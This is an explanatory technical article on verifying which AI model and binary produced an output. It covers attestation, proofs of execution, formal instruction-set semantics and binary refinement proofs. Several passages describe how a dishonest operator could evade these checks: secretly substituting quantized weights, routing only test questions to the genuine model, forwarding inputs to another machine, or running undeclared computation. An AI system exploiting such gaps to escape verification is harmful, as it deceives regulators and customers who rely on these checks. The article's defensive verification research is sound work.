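# Can verified processor semantics prove which AI software ran?

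## What it means to prove that a given binary and given weights ran

For several widely used processor families, researchers have defined mathematically what each instruction does. With such a definition, a computer can check proofs about the machine code that a processor runs. Regulators, customers and governments want to know which program and which AI model produced a given answer on a machine that somebody else controls. How much the definitions help with this depends on what exactly has to be proved.

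Suppose a company may deploy only the model version that an auditor has tested. A regulator asks about one output, y. The company replies that binary B with weights W, the tested pair, produced y from input x. The company owns both the machine and the logs. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (Sokolov, 2026) considers a similar case and explains why the logs cannot prove the company's claim. The company's own software wrote every field in them, so if somebody had secretly swapped the model, the record could be complete and correctly signed but still false.

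### The terms

A *binary* is the machine code that a processor executes, as opposed to the source code that programmers write. The *weights* are a model's learned numbers. The binary reads them as data, so one binary can run many models, and a claim about which AI ran has to cover both the binary and the weights. A cryptographic *hash* reduces a file of any size to a short string (32 bytes for the common function SHA-256), and nobody can feasibly find a second file with the same string. The weights of a model with 70 billion parameters, at two bytes each, fill 140 gigabytes, but two parties can agree on which weights they mean by comparing 32 bytes. A *measurement* is a hash of code or data that a machine computes while loading it and records to report later.

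The *instruction set architecture* (ISA) is the contract between software and processor. It defines the instructions, registers and memory that programs can see, and what each instruction does to them. *ISA Semantics for ARMv8-A, RISC-V, and CHERI-MIPS* (Armstrong, Bauereiss and colleagues, 2019) describes such a contract as the "envelope of allowed behaviour" for every processor of a family. Vendors publish it in thousands of pages, mostly of prose and pseudocode. An *ISA semantics* is the same contract written as a mathematical definition, precise enough to compute with and to prove theorems about. The *microarchitecture* is the way a particular chip carries out the contract, with caches, pipelines and predictors that the ISA does not specify. Engineers describe the circuit in a source language at *register-transfer level* (RTL), and software tools turn that description into the chip's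 layout.

An *attestation* is a signed report of what a machine measured, made with a key held in hardware. A *trusted execution environment* (TEE) is a processor mode that isolates a program or virtual machine from the machine's operator and can attest to it. The *trusted computing base* is everything that must work correctly for a security claim to hold. Its *root of trust* is the hardware, key and first code on which every later check depends. *RFC 9334* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues), the Internet Engineering Task Force's reference architecture for attestation, uses that term for components that somebody, usually the manufacturer, has to vouch for because the machine generates no evidence about them.

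### Five propositions

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the two fields, expresses the whole claim as one equation, Output = Program(Input), which a "trusted computer" certifies. Most of the difficulty is in establishing that the computer can be trusted. For the company's claim to the regulator to hold, five things must be true.

1. **Identity.** The bytes that the machine measured are B and W.
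2. **Execution.** What the machine measured is what it ran, unaltered.
3. **Behaviour.** Under the ISA semantics, B applied to W and x yields y.
4. **Fidelity.** This chip obeys the ISA semantics.
5. **Report.** This chip signed the report, and the report is about this run.

Identity and execution together establish that the processor ran binary B with weights W. Fidelity means that the physical event was an instance of the computation the semantics defines, and behaviour means that the output y is the result of that computation. The report conveys all this to a regulator who was not present. Any one of these five conditions can fail while the other four hold.

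Identity fails when the company loads other weights, for example a quantized copy of W, which stores each number in fewer bits and costs less to run. The copy has a different hash but produces almost the same text. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, trained four kinds of text classifier to tell the outputs of four models from those of their quantized copies. The classifiers were 48.7% to 51.65% accurate, which is about chance, although the same method separates different models about 98% of the time. Comparing hashes reveals the swap, provided that the measurement covers the weights. Sokolov points out that not all deployments measure the model file today.

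A correct attestation of software in memory does not prove that the software ran. *A Verified Architecture for Proofs of Execution on Remote Devices* (De Oliveira Nunes, Eldefrawy and colleagues, 2019) lists what attestation leaves open. The software may never have run, or an interrupt or reset may have stopped it partway. Other software may have altered it between the run and the measurement, which is a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. The output may also not have come from the program. The paper defines a *proof of execution*, which shows that a device executed particular software and cryptographically ties the results to that execution. The implementation is for single-core microcontrollers with about 64 kilobytes of addressable memory, which are far simpler than a server that runs a large model.

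B's behaviour can be wrong even when its hash is right. Suppose B loads W, forwards x to another machine, and returns whatever comes back. The measurement is right, nobody tampered with the run, the chip is sound and the signature is valid, but W had no part in y. To rule this out, the verifier has to establish what B does, either by reading B and proving things about it or by recomputing the result. Language models usually pick each word partly at random, so recomputation works only if x includes the settings and the state of the random number generator. Even then, Sokolov notes, a second machine reproduces y only if it does the arithmetic in the same order, because rounding makes the sum of three floating-point numbers depend on which two are added first.

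Fidelity fails if the chip's multiplier gives wrong products for a few operands, or if the chip contains a circuit that is not in its published design. A theorem about B under the semantics then no longer applies to the chip.

Sokolov ran a small experiment on a software emulation of a trusted platform module, a security chip that stores measurements and signs them. The signed statement covered the hash of the recorded outcome and a fresh random number from the checker. The check failed when Sokolov replayed an old statement against a new random number, and when a forged outcome was presented with a genuine signature. A changed model measurement did not match the reference value. Because the experiment used an emulator, and a stand-in value instead of the hash of a real model file, it supports the logic of the protocol but no claim about hardware.

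### Why the semantics does not identify the program

An ISA semantics defines what every binary does. This makes it useful as a foundation for proofs, but it also means that the semantics alone cannot be used to prove which binary ran.

Even a flawless proof that a chip is correct gives no reason to think that it ran one program rather than another. For example, a one-instruction program in RISC-V, an open instruction set, could be `add a0, a0, a0`, which doubles the value in register a0, or `mul a0, a0, a0`, which squares it. As machine code, the two instructions differ in one bit out of 32. The RISC-V semantics defines both, and a chip that obeys the semantics runs either one correctly.

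The output may not identify the program either. A program that doubles its input and one that squares it both return 4 on input 2. On input 3 they return 6 and 9, so an output of 6 rules out squaring, but it doesn't establish doubling, because a program that always returns 6 would return it too. Similarly, the binary's hash doesn't identify the weights. A binary that multiplies its input by a number stored in memory will double the input if that number is 2 and triple it if the number is 3, but its hash is the same in both cases.

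The general argument is short. Let s be the complete state of the machine at the start, including the program, the weights and the input in its memory, and let Sem(s) be the set of runs that the semantics allows from s. Fidelity is a statement about all starting states:

for every s, the chip's run from s belongs to Sem(s).

The company's claim is about one starting state, namely that on this occasion s contained B, W and x. A statement that holds for every s cannot single one out. (A proof that a record player reproduces every record faithfully would leave open which record was on it last night.)

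So the semantics bears directly on two of the five links. It defines the function in the behaviour link, and it is the standard for judging fidelity. It helps with execution only indirectly, through proofs about the code that does the measuring. Suppose that the processor always starts at a fixed address in read-only memory, where a short program M is stored. M hashes a region of memory, stores the hash where later software cannot overwrite it, and jumps into the region. With a semantics, one can try to prove that the code that runs after M is the code M hashed, whatever else the memory holds, and that nothing alters that code during the run. If both proofs succeed and the chip obeys the semantics, one can rely on the hash to identify the program that ran.

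In VRASED, the verified design on which De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues built, the measuring code sits in read-only memory and uses a formally verified keyed hash. A small circuit monitors seven of the processor's signals and resets the device if software breaks the rules. A model checker, a program that searches all reachable states of a design, confirmed that the circuit enforces its rules. The root of trust is the premise, which no theorem proves, that the physical device contains this circuit and this code and that nobody else has its key.

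*A Formal Foundation for Secure Remote Execution of Enclaves* (Subramanyan, Sinha and colleagues, 2017) formalizes the same division of labour, in which measurement identifies the program and the semantics then determines what it may do. An enclave is a program in a protected region of memory that no other software on the machine can access. The meaning of an enclave e, written ⟦e⟧, is the set of all its possible execution traces, one for each sequence of inputs. A platform provides *secure remote execution* if every trace of e on it belongs to ⟦e⟧ and an attacker can observe no more than a stated part of the trace. This definition takes e as given. In the proof, the user sends e over a channel that the attacker controls, so the enclave e′ that the platform launches may not be e. If the measurements of e and e′ differ, the user gets no guarantee. If they agree, the two enclaves have the same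 initial state, and a separate determinism property then ensures that they produce the same traces for the same inputs.

The machine-checked proofs cover models of two designs, Intel's SGX and MIT's Sanctum, for single-threaded programs. With multiple threads, an ISA often allows several results, and the behaviour link then shows only that y is one of them.

### When the owner is the adversary

This kind of proof has to hold up even if the machine's owner is dishonest, whereas most computer security protects the owner from outsiders. Verification researchers call the party that runs the system and makes the claim the *prover*, and the party that checks the claim the *verifier*. The prover has months to prepare. It chooses what the machine boots, installs its firmware, buys its memory, controls access to the building, and decides which of thousands of machines will answer a challenge.

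Birkholz and colleagues point out that physical possession of a device makes a number of attacks possible, so a verifier may reasonably trust a device on its own premises but not the same device in somebody else's hands. For an outside verifier, the hardware in an AI company's data centre is in somebody else's hands. Any published guarantee therefore depends on which attacker it assumes. Subramanyan and colleagues assume that the attacker has taken over the operating system, the hypervisor (the layer that runs virtual machines), the network and the disks. This covers a hostile owner who works only through software, but not one who opens the case. *AEX* (2026), a scheme for signing the answers of hosted language models, detects tampering by networks and middlemen, but if the signer itself is malicious, the signature shows only that this signer signed. The paper lists exact weights and hardware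 among the things the scheme does not prove.

Secure remote execution does not prevent an owner from refusing to run B. But the verifier will notice the refusal, because the attestation will be missing and nobody can forge it.

### Who wants such proofs

The weakest verifier is a commercial customer. A customer who pays for a large model may get a smaller or quantized one, because it is cheaper to serve or because the advertised one is overloaded. Cai and colleagues show that the customer can learn little from text alone. A statistical test comparing samples from the service with samples from the genuine model usually missed quantized copies of smaller models. Its detection rate was below 20% and mostly near the 5% expected by chance. A provider can also mix genuine and substitute answers, or recognise test questions and route only those to the real model. *API-TAIL* (2026) addresses providers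 who substitute on only a small share of requests, and requires a false-alarm rate of at most 10% for every honest provider in its evaluation. This is hard because honest providers also differ in how they serve the same weights. Such a customer cares about W but mostly not about the exact bytes of B, so a proof of all five links would give more than the customer needs.

A regulator has more at stake, and it has more power because the law can compel access to records, staff and sites. Two of its questions are whether the deployed model is the one that passed an evaluation, and whether the evaluation ran as reported. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes running safety benchmarks inside a TEE and publishing the results with hashes of the weights and code. Users would later receive attestations with the model's answers, so they could check that they were talking to the audited model. Neither the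 developer's weights nor the auditor's test questions would have to be revealed. A regulator and a domestic company may also be willing to trust the same chip maker, which would make it easier for them to agree on a root of trust.

Two rival states may have no processor maker that they both trust. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues describe rules that states might want to check, including limits on military models, a halt on deploying a model while it poses unmanageable risks, and a promise to share access to a specific model. To check any of these, the verifier must first establish that the declared models and outputs were produced as declared. A regulator faces the same problem, but with a less capable opponent. Baker, Kulp and colleagues count untrusted suppliers among the "severe security challenges" for checks built into the chip. *Fingerprinting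 All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) assumes this lack of trust and moves the check from the processor to the data centre's connection with the outside world.

Interest in this third kind of verifier is growing. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) explores how far the two countries could cooperate on verification. David (in Somerville) (2026) reports in *Recent work on AI workload verification* that the tools are not ready to deploy, but Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, expect that five years of serious effort could make rules on data-centre computation verifiable. The five propositions are also not enough for a rival state, because they cover only one run. A prover could establish them for every run it declares while doing the forbidden work on other chips. Baker and colleagues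 therefore treat the search for undeclared computation as a separate task.

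## Formal semantics of an instruction set

Two of the five links, behaviour and fidelity, need a definition of what every instruction does. The definition starts from the *machine state* s, which is everything that software can see or change. On a small RISC-V processor, s consists of the program counter (pc), which holds the address of the current instruction, 32 registers numbered x0 to x31, the memory, and some control registers for matters such as privilege. A function then computes the next state:

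s′ = step(s)

The step function fetches the bits at the address in the program counter, pc. A *decode* function turns them into an instruction with named fields, and an *execute* function computes the new state, s′. If the bits are not a valid instruction, or the instruction cannot go ahead, s′ is the state in which the processor has raised an exception and is about to run the code that handles it.

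The behaviour link is now a statement that one can prove or refute. Let s₀ be a state with B, W and x in memory. The claim is that applying step to s₀ enough times leads to a state with y in the agreed place.

### One instruction worked through

JALR ("jump and link register") jumps to an address held in a register and saves the return address. Programs use it to call functions and return from them. RISC-V International, which maintains the instruction set, defines JALR in a few sentences of prose in *RV32I Base Integer Instruction Set, Version 2.1*, and again as code in *jalr* (2024).

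Suppose that the 32-bit word at address pc is 0x005280E7. Decoding cuts it into fields:

| Bits 31–20 | Bits 19–15 | Bits 14–12 | Bits 11–7 | Bits 6–0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000000000101 | 00101 | 000 | 00001 | 1100111 |
| offset 5 | base register x5 | marks JALR | destination register x1 | marks JALR |

Execution then goes as follows, for a base register b and a destination register d:

1. t = x[b] + offset. The offset is a signed number, and the sum wraps around at the width of the register.
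2. target = t with its lowest bit set to 0.
3. If target is not a multiple of 4, and the processor has no 16-bit instructions, s′ is the state after a misaligned-address exception.
4. Otherwise s′ equals s except that pc becomes target and x[d] becomes the old pc + 4. (If d is 0, the processor discards the return address, because x0 always holds zero.)

With pc = 0x1000 and x5 = 0x2000, t is 0x2005 and target is 0x2004. In the new state, pc is 0x2004, x1 is 0x1004, and everything else is unchanged. The last condition matters as much as the others because proofs about programs constantly rely on an instruction leaving other registers and memory unchanged.

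According to the manual, clearing the lowest bit makes the hardware slightly simpler and lets programs store a spare bit of information in a function's address. With an offset of 6 instead of 5, the target would be 0x2006. A processor with only 32-bit instructions would then raise an exception and leave x1 unchanged, while one that also has 16-bit instructions would jump. If b and d are the same register, the processor has to read the base before it saves the return address. Otherwise it would jump to an address at or near the instruction after the JALR, regardless of the intended target.

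JALR is among the simpler of the 40 instructions in the 32-bit base set. A load from memory also has to translate a virtual address into a physical one, which may take several more memory reads and can fail in several ways.

### Sail

Researchers at Cambridge, Edinburgh, SRI International and elsewhere developed Sail, a language for writing such definitions. It looks like the pseudocode in a processor manual. In Sail, the second step of JALR is `let target = [addr with 0 = bitzero]`. A type checker tracks the length of every string of bits, so adding a 12-bit offset to a 64-bit register without first extending the offset causes an error.

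RISC-V International has adopted a Sail model as its official formal specification. Its *Formal Specification of the RISC-V ISA* lists what the Sail tools generate from this model: a C++ emulator that boots Linux, FreeBSD and the seL4 kernel, and definitions for Isabelle, Rocq and Lean, which are theorem provers, programs that check each step of the proofs people write in them. A reference model in SystemVerilog, a language for designing circuits, is in progress. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of Observational Correctness for the CHERIoT-Ibex Processor* (2025) already uses a Sail specification in hardware model checking. The Lean definitions are used in proofs about machine code. For example, the proof for *SafeJIT* (2026), a compiler that generates code while a program runs, covers the instructions the compiler emits.

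A single source lets everyone who uses it benefit from the same testing. Armstrong and colleagues describe how, before Sail, many groups wrote their own small models of part of an instruction set, each for one prover and one purpose, and none tied to a vendor's reference. If the emulator and the prover definitions come from the same source, successfully booting Linux on the emulator is also evidence that the prover definitions are correct.

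This works only if the translations agree with each other, which no one has proved. Armstrong and colleagues judged that a proof would take prohibitive effort, so they tested the translation instead. They extracted an emulator from the Isabelle version of one model and ran that model's test suite on it. Later tools in the chain can also be wrong. While writing a Sail semantics for x86, Ueyama and Shinagawa (*sail-x86*, 2026) found a bug in Isla, a tool that runs Sail definitions on unknown inputs. Isla had produced a false counterexample for two equivalent instruction sequences. Anyone who relies on a proof about B therefore has to include the Sail translators and tools in the trusted computing base.

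### Arm's own definitions, and L3

Arm's manuals have long described instructions in a pseudocode called ASL (Architecture Specification Language), which at first existed only on paper. Alastair Reid led an effort inside the company to make it executable, and Arm now uses the result in its documentation, its architecture design and its hardware validation. In 2017 it released large parts in machine-readable form, but without tools to run them or reason about them. (A guide for readers, Arm's *Architecture Specification Language Readers’ Guide* (2025), followed eight years later.)

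Armstrong and colleagues wrote a program that translates ASL into Sail. The public Armv8.3-A specification came to about 23,000 lines of Sail, with 1,479 functions. For a fuller version that Arm had not published, they had to patch 525 of roughly 30,000 lines by hand. The size comes from the privileged parts of the architecture. During a Linux boot, each instruction made about 800 calls to auxiliary functions on average, many to check permissions and exception levels. The developers of Sail have since released an essentially complete sequential Arm model with Arm's permission. In *ArchSem*, Pérami, Bauereiss and colleagues (2026) work in Rocq and Isabelle with all of Armv9.4-A, about 400,000 lines.

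L3, by Anthony Fox, is an older specification language that influenced Sail's design. It generates definitions for the provers Isabelle and HOL4. L3 models are written by hand from the manuals. The PROSPER project extended an L3 model of Armv8 far enough to verify a hypervisor, and the proof of seL4's machine code uses an Armv7 model from the same line of work. An independently written model can expose a mistake in the vendor's definition, because the two will disagree. But it is also one person's reading of thousands of pages that the vendor keeps revising. An automatic translation of the vendor's definition keeps up with the revisions, but it also copies the vendor's mistakes.

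### Can a specification be verified?

A proof relates two mathematical objects. Researchers can prove a binary or a chip design correct against the semantics, but they have no higher formal specification against which to prove the semantics itself. It should match the manual's prose, the behaviour of real processors and the architects' intentions. Researchers therefore *validate* a semantics by testing and review, and "verified processor semantics" can only mean a semantics that is supported by good evidence or that has been proved to have certain properties.

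*Interaction Tree Semantics for RISC-V* (2026) defines RISC-V independently in Rocq, and 131 machine-checked lemmas support the correctness of individual instructions. Its developers still found places where they had misread the specification by running the official test suites on a simulator extracted from the definition. A lemma can't expose a misreading of the specification if the lemma and the definition share it.

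Proofs about a semantics find errors of another kind. Armstrong and colleagues proved that Arm's address translation, whose central function alone runs to over 500 lines, agrees with a much simpler function under stated conditions. In the process they found a missing byte-order reversal and several possible uses of uninitialised variables, which Arm confirmed. *Rigorous engineering for hardware security*, by Nienhuis, Joannou and colleagues, covers CHERI-MIPS, a research architecture in which every pointer carries bounds and permissions that the hardware enforces. It proves, for arbitrary code, that a program cannot increase the permissions it starts with until it passes control to another protection domain. Such proofs are useful because every chip that obeys a flawed specification inherits the flaw. But this proof checks only one property, and a theorem about permissions could remain true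 even if the specification defined ordinary integer addition as subtraction.

Most of the evidence is therefore from tests. Arm has a suite of over 30,000 test programs that a processor must pass before Arm approves it. Armstrong and colleagues ran the 15,400 that used only features their translation supported. Twenty-four of these, or 0.15%, passed on Arm's original and failed on the Sail version. Twelve of the failures involved floating-point square roots, eight involved a wrongly raised exception, and four involved marking memory pages as modified. The comparison shows that the translation is faithful. It is weaker evidence that Arm's original is right, although Arm's chips must pass the same tests.

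Booting an operating system tests how the parts of a processor model work together. Ueyama and Shinagawa ran every instruction they modelled on both their emulator and real processors, and compared the resulting registers, flags and memory. These tests missed a serious error. When a memory access crossed a page boundary, the model translated only the first address and continued into neighbouring physical memory. The error appeared as corrupted memory once Linux mapped neighbouring virtual pages to distant physical ones. But booting does not exercise the whole model. In the 2019 work, booting FreeBSD exercised 84.8% of the code generated from the MIPS model, while a dedicated test suite exercised 97.8%. Arm's model booted a Linux kernel from 2016 but had trouble with newer ones, apparently because an expected page fault did not occur. Its developers had not found the cause when they published.

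RISC-V also has Spike, a simulator that engineers long used as the de facto reference. In 2019 the Sail model passed all 181 applicable tests, and its execution trace matched Spike's on all but one. Work on the model had also turned up bugs in Spike. The vector extension, whose instructions process many numbers at once, matters most for AI arithmetic on a CPU. It is newer and much harder to specify, because an instruction's effect depends on settings that the program changes as it runs. In June 2026, *Sail-RISC-V and Spike for RISC-V Vector*, by Schlägl, Ruep and Große, compared the Sail model with Spike on this extension, using positive tests that contain only valid instructions and negative tests that also contain instructions a processor should reject.

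| Deviation from Spike | Negative tests | Positive tests |
|---|---|---|
| Sail model executes what Spike rejects | 1,803 | 0 |
| Sail model aborts where Spike rejects | 1,038 | 0 |
| Results differ | 16 | 191 |
| Sail model aborts where Spike executes | 11 | 3 |
| Total | 2,868 of 76,955 (3.73%) | 194 of 85,338 (0.23%) |

These rates come from tests generated to reach unusual cases, so they don't estimate how often the model would be wrong about an ordinary program. Some of the deviations are also not faults in Sail. Four instructions account for all the differing results. Two of them add up the elements of a vector, and the specification lets a processor add them in any order, so rounding can produce different answers that are both correct. The other two are saturating subtractions, for which the Sail model failed to set a flag, and Schlägl and colleagues confirmed this as a bug. They also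 confirmed that the fourteen aborts on instructions that Spike executes were due to bugs in Sail. They suspect that the model does not yet cover all the prohibited uses of vector instructions, but they did not establish this case by case.

The negative tests matter here because the prover supplies B and may be dishonest. Compilers do not normally emit invalid instructions, but the prover could add one that the semantics executes and the chip rejects. A proof about B would then describe a different execution from the one on the chip, which would jump to its exception handler. A verifier can guard against this by accepting only binaries whose instructions lie in the well-tested part of the semantics.

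The researchers settled which was right by reading the written vector specification, and found that the official Sail model contradicted it. RISC-V International can declare the formal text authoritative, which would make it correct by definition, but in practice engineers still correct it against the prose.

### What the semantics leaves open or out

Even a flawless ISA semantics often allows several behaviours, because the ISA itself does. For example, a RISC-V chip may either carry out a load from a misaligned address or raise an exception. It may update a memory page's "modified" bit itself or leave that to the operating system. The official model reads such choices from a configuration file. A proof about B must either hold for every permitted choice or assume particular ones, and in the second case the verifier must know which choices this chip makes. A dishonest chip maker can also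 exploit this freedom. Nienhuis and colleagues point out that a compromised chip could leak information through its permitted choices while fully conforming to the architecture.

The equation s′ = step(s) holds only for a processor core working alone. Pérami and colleagues give an example for Arm in which two memory locations, p and q, start at 0. One core writes 1 to p and then, after a barrier instruction that keeps the writes in order, writes 1 to q. Another core reads q, goes through a conditional branch that depends on the value, and reads p. It can find 1 in q and still find 0 in p, because it may read p early, before it has settled the branch. This could not happen if the cores took turns updating one shared state, since p was already 1 when q became 1.

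A semantics for several cores therefore treats an instruction as a series of requests to read or write registers and memory, and a separate *concurrency model* determines which values a read may return. This matters even for simple instructions such as JALR. The concurrent specification of RISC-V allows JALR to write the return address before it reads the base register, as long as the jump still uses the old value, but the sequential Sail definition of 2019 excluded that behaviour. For ordinary programs, there are solid concurrency models of Arm, RISC-V, x86 and IBM's Power. For operating-system features such as page tables and exceptions, Pérami and colleagues know of established models only for Arm, and those still have open questions. A semantics for a server that runs a large AI model needs both kinds of concurrency model, because the server uses dozens of cores under an operating system.

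The semantics covers only the processor. *ArchSem* does not cover interrupt controllers, the units that control which memory a device may access, or input and output in general. It also excludes GPUs and other accelerators, which do most of a large AI model's arithmetic. To boot an operating system, developers connect the processor model to simulated disks, timers and keyboards that have no formal definition.

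The formal semantics deliberately omits time, power and most cache behavior, because an instruction set defines what each instruction computes and leaves its speed to the chip maker. A chip maker that claims support for the RISC-V extension Zkt promises that the time certain instructions take does not depend on the data they process. Cryptographic code needs this guarantee because an observer could otherwise infer a key from timing. The official Sail model lists Zkt among its supported extensions with the note "no impact on model". A chip that violates the guarantee therefore has the same semantics as one that meets it, and no theorem about that semantics can distinguish the two.

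### What is public for x86

Many servers use x86-64 processors from Intel or AMD, but no vendor has published a complete formal semantics for these processors. Intel Labs has built an executable specification language, starting from the open-source interpreter for Arm's ASL. *Forthcoming language changes* (Intel Labs, 2025) explains why the language later dropped compatibility with ASL. Intel has released a preview of an executable specification of its instruction set, but the preview omits features an operating system needs. Modelling a boot is an unofficial goal that the company expects to take "a few more years".

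Outsiders have filled much of the gap. Ueyama and Shinagawa count 4,218 instructions in Intel's manual of February 2026 and compare three public models:

| Model | Instructions | Operating-system features |
|---|---|---|
| K semantics (2019) | 1,632 (39%) | none |
| x86isa | 1,183 (28%) | segments, paging, some exceptions |
| sail-x86 (2026) | 4,043 (96%) | segments, paging, exceptions, virtualization and others |

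The K semantics is named after the framework it is written in. *A Complete Formal Semantics of x86-64 User-Level Instruction Set Architecture*, by Dasgupta, Park and colleagues, covered all the non-deprecated sequential instructions available to ordinary programs on Intel's Haswell generation, 3,155 variants by their count. The figure of 39% is much lower because the manual has grown and because the newer count includes instructions for operating systems and counts variants differently. x86isa is written in the theorem prover ACL2, and its developers use it for proofs about machine code. According to ACL2's *X86ISA INTRODUCTION*, the value of such a model for those proofs depends directly on its completeness and accuracy.

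Ueyama and Shinagawa did most of the work on sail-x86 in about four weeks, using Anthropic's Claude to translate the manual. They judged correctness by the behavior of real processors, because a language model that had misunderstood an instruction would repeat the mistake in its tests. They ran about 140,000 tests on an AMD processor and 142,000 on an Intel one, and the emulator boots Linux, FreeBSD and Windows 95.

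The tests also exposed an error in Intel's manual. In its pseudocode, shifting a 32-bit register by zero places wrote nothing. Real processors write the unchanged value back, which clears the upper half of the surrounding 64-bit register. Intel corrected the manual in June 2026. A discrepancy over BSF, an instruction that finds the lowest 1 in a string of bits, is harder to resolve. Intel's manual leaves the result undefined if there is no 1, but Linux relies on the destination keeping its old value, and would not boot on the emulator until the model did the same. AMD's manual guarantees this behaviour, and both test processors showed it. sail-x86 is now stricter than Intel's manual on this point, so a future Intel chip could follow the manual without matching the model.

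The remaining gaps in sail-x86 matter for AI. It has no concurrency model, so it describes only one core. It also passes floating-point arithmetic to external C and C++ functions that are not part of the formal semantics, whereas Arm's ASL defines several floating-point operations as exact calculations with fractions, followed by rounding. Running a language model on a CPU consists largely of multiplying and adding floating-point numbers, so a theorem about that binary under sail-x86 would leave out the arithmetic that computes y from W and x.

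The missing 4% includes SGX, Intel's instructions for enclaves, and SMX, its instructions for starting a machine from a measured state. Ueyama and Shinagawa left these and several other extensions out because they modelled only what they could test on their own machines. They expect adding them to take more work of the same kind. The most complete public semantics of x86 therefore does not yet define the instructions these Intel processors use to measure and isolate software.

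## Proving what a binary does under the semantics

An emulator generated from the ISA semantics can check the behaviour link for a single input by running B on it. A proof can cover all inputs, but only by comparing B with a separate description of what B should compute. That description is a specification of the system calls for an operating system kernel, and it would be the neural network's arithmetic for a program that runs a language model.

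### Refinement

Let ⟦P⟧ be the set of behaviours that the semantics allows for a program P. A binary B *refines* its source program C if

⟦B⟧ ⊆ ⟦C⟧.

The ISA semantics determines the left side, and the source language's semantics determines the right. The relation is "subset" rather than "equals" because source languages leave some choices open. C, for example, does not fix the order in which a program evaluates a function's arguments, so the compiler picks one.

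Refinements compose, so if S specifies what the program should do, and ⟦B⟧ ⊆ ⟦C⟧ and ⟦C⟧ ⊆ ⟦S⟧, then ⟦B⟧ ⊆ ⟦S⟧. One team can prove that the source refines the specification and another can prove that the binary refines the source, with different tools and years apart. If no behaviour in ⟦S⟧ lets one program overwrite another's memory, no behaviour of B does either. The combined proof holds only if both teams use the same ⟦C⟧, and they can easily formalize the C language in slightly different ways.

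C also has *undefined behaviour*. If a program overflows a signed integer or follows a null pointer, the C standard no longer restricts what the compiled code may do. Practical refinement statements are therefore conditional. Spinale (2025) gives one for single functions in *A Deep Dive into seL4’s Binary Verification Story*. Write C(c) for the result of a C function on input c, A(a) for the result of its machine code from processor state a, and Err for a forbidden operation. The statement is then roughly:

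if c corresponds to a, and C(c) ≠ Err, then A(a) ≠ Err, and C(c) corresponds to A(a).

"Corresponds" refers to the calling convention, which sets the register or stack slot that holds each argument or result. Memory contents must also match. Somebody has to prove separately that C never reaches Err.

### Three routes to a proved binary

A *verified compiler* comes with a proof that its output refines its input, for every program it accepts. The best known are CompCert, which compiles C, and CakeML, which compiles a functional language of the ML family. There is good evidence that such proofs help. Sewell, Myreen and Klein's *Translation Validation for a Verified OS Kernel* cites a compiler-testing study that found 325 previously unknown defects in 11 C compilers. Five were in CompCert, all in the part its proof did not cover. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* quotes the same study's finding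 that about six CPU-years of testing a later version of CompCert produced no wrongly compiled program.

*Translation validation* checks a compiler's output instead of verifying the compiler itself. It works with ordinary compilers such as GCC, but developers have to repeat the check for every build, and it can fail on a correct binary.

The remaining route is to prove things about the machine code directly, without any source. Palmskog, Lindner and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy Verification of RISC-V Binaries Using Symbolic Execution in HolBA*, demonstrate it on a two-instruction function that adds one to its argument. The bytes are 00150513, which adds 1 to register x10, and 00008067, a JALR that returns to the caller. Their toolchain, HolBA, works inside the theorem prover HOL4 and proceeds as follows:

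1. It translates the instructions into a small intermediate language and proves that the translation behaves like the original under an L3 model of RISC-V.
2. The user states a contract: if x10 holds v at the start, it holds v + 1 at the end.
3. HolBA runs the translated program on symbols instead of numbers, which covers every value of v at once, and proves each step.
4. It carries the resulting theorem back to the RISC-V code.

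Palmskog and colleagues applied this to the main loop of a ChaCha20 encryption program, whose disassembly has 847 instructions, and to 81 instructions of handwritten assembly that save and restore a program's registers in a small kernel. They had to write the specifications by hand. Analysis time depends on more than the code's length. Analysing one round of the AES cipher took 5.5 seconds for an optimised binary of 264 instructions and 68 seconds for an unoptimised one of 637. Islaris, another group's tool, also verifies machine code directly, but against the Sail definitions of Arm and RISC-V. It uses Isla to reduce each instruction's long definition to the cases that can occur, and does the remaining proof in Rocq.

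Direct proof can establish properties that source code cannot express. *Proof-Producing Symbolic Execution for Binary Code Verification* (Lindner, Guanciale and Dam, 2023) proves bounds on the running time of a control loop on the Arm Cortex-M0, a very simple processor. Direct proof also suits hand-tuned code. AWS's *Formally verified AES-XTS* describes a proof about optimised Arm assembly that decrypts stored data in pieces of 16 bytes to 16 megabytes.

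Direct proof also suits an outside verifier, because the theorem is about particular bytes and a measurement is a hash of particular bytes, so the verifier doesn't need to trust anything in between. a16z crypto's *Trust boundary and review guide* uses a similar check for some arithmetic routines, comparing the compiled bytes with the bytes in the theorem. But compilers often copy a short routine into the functions that call it and optimise the result. For those copies, the guide lists the Rust compiler as trusted.

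### How the seL4 proof reaches the binary

The largest published use of translation validation is on seL4, a microkernel, which is an operating system kernel that provides only essentials such as threads, memory protection and communication between programs. In 2009 its developers finished a machine-checked proof, in the prover Isabelle/HOL, that its C code refines its specification. In 2013 Sewell and colleagues extended the proof from about 9,500 lines of C to the 11,736 instructions GCC compiled them into.

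They had tried CompCert first. Its definition of C is written for the Coq prover (now Rocq), whose logic is not directly compatible with Isabelle's. The two definitions of C might also differ where kernel developers deliberately break the C standard to control hardware, in which case the two proofs would not have shared one ⟦C⟧. Spinale adds that CompCert produces slower code than GCC.

Sewell and colleagues illustrate the method with a function that returns (i + j) / 2 for two unsigned 32-bit numbers.

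On the C side, a parser turns the source into the same Isabelle definition that the 2009 proof uses. The parser adds a guard wherever the C standard forbids something, such as following a null pointer. The earlier proof showed that the kernel never violates these guards, so the new proof can assume it. A second program converts the function into a graph of simple steps, and Isabelle checks a proof that the graph refines the C definition.

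On the binary side, GCC has compiled the function to three instructions: an addition, a right shift by one place, and a return. A *decompiler* inside HOL4 evaluates the L3 model of the Arm instruction set on each instruction and proves what that instruction changes. It combines the results into one function, (r1 + r0) >>> 1, and proves that if the processor starts at the first byte of these instructions, it will reach the return address with this value in register r0. Another program converts the function into the same kind of graph, but Sewell and colleagues did not prove this conversion correct.

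An SMT solver then compares the two graphs. Such a solver looks for values that make a formula true, or shows that there are none. Here it looks for an i and a j for which (i + j) / 2 differs from (j + i) >>> 1. There are none, so the machine code refines the C function.

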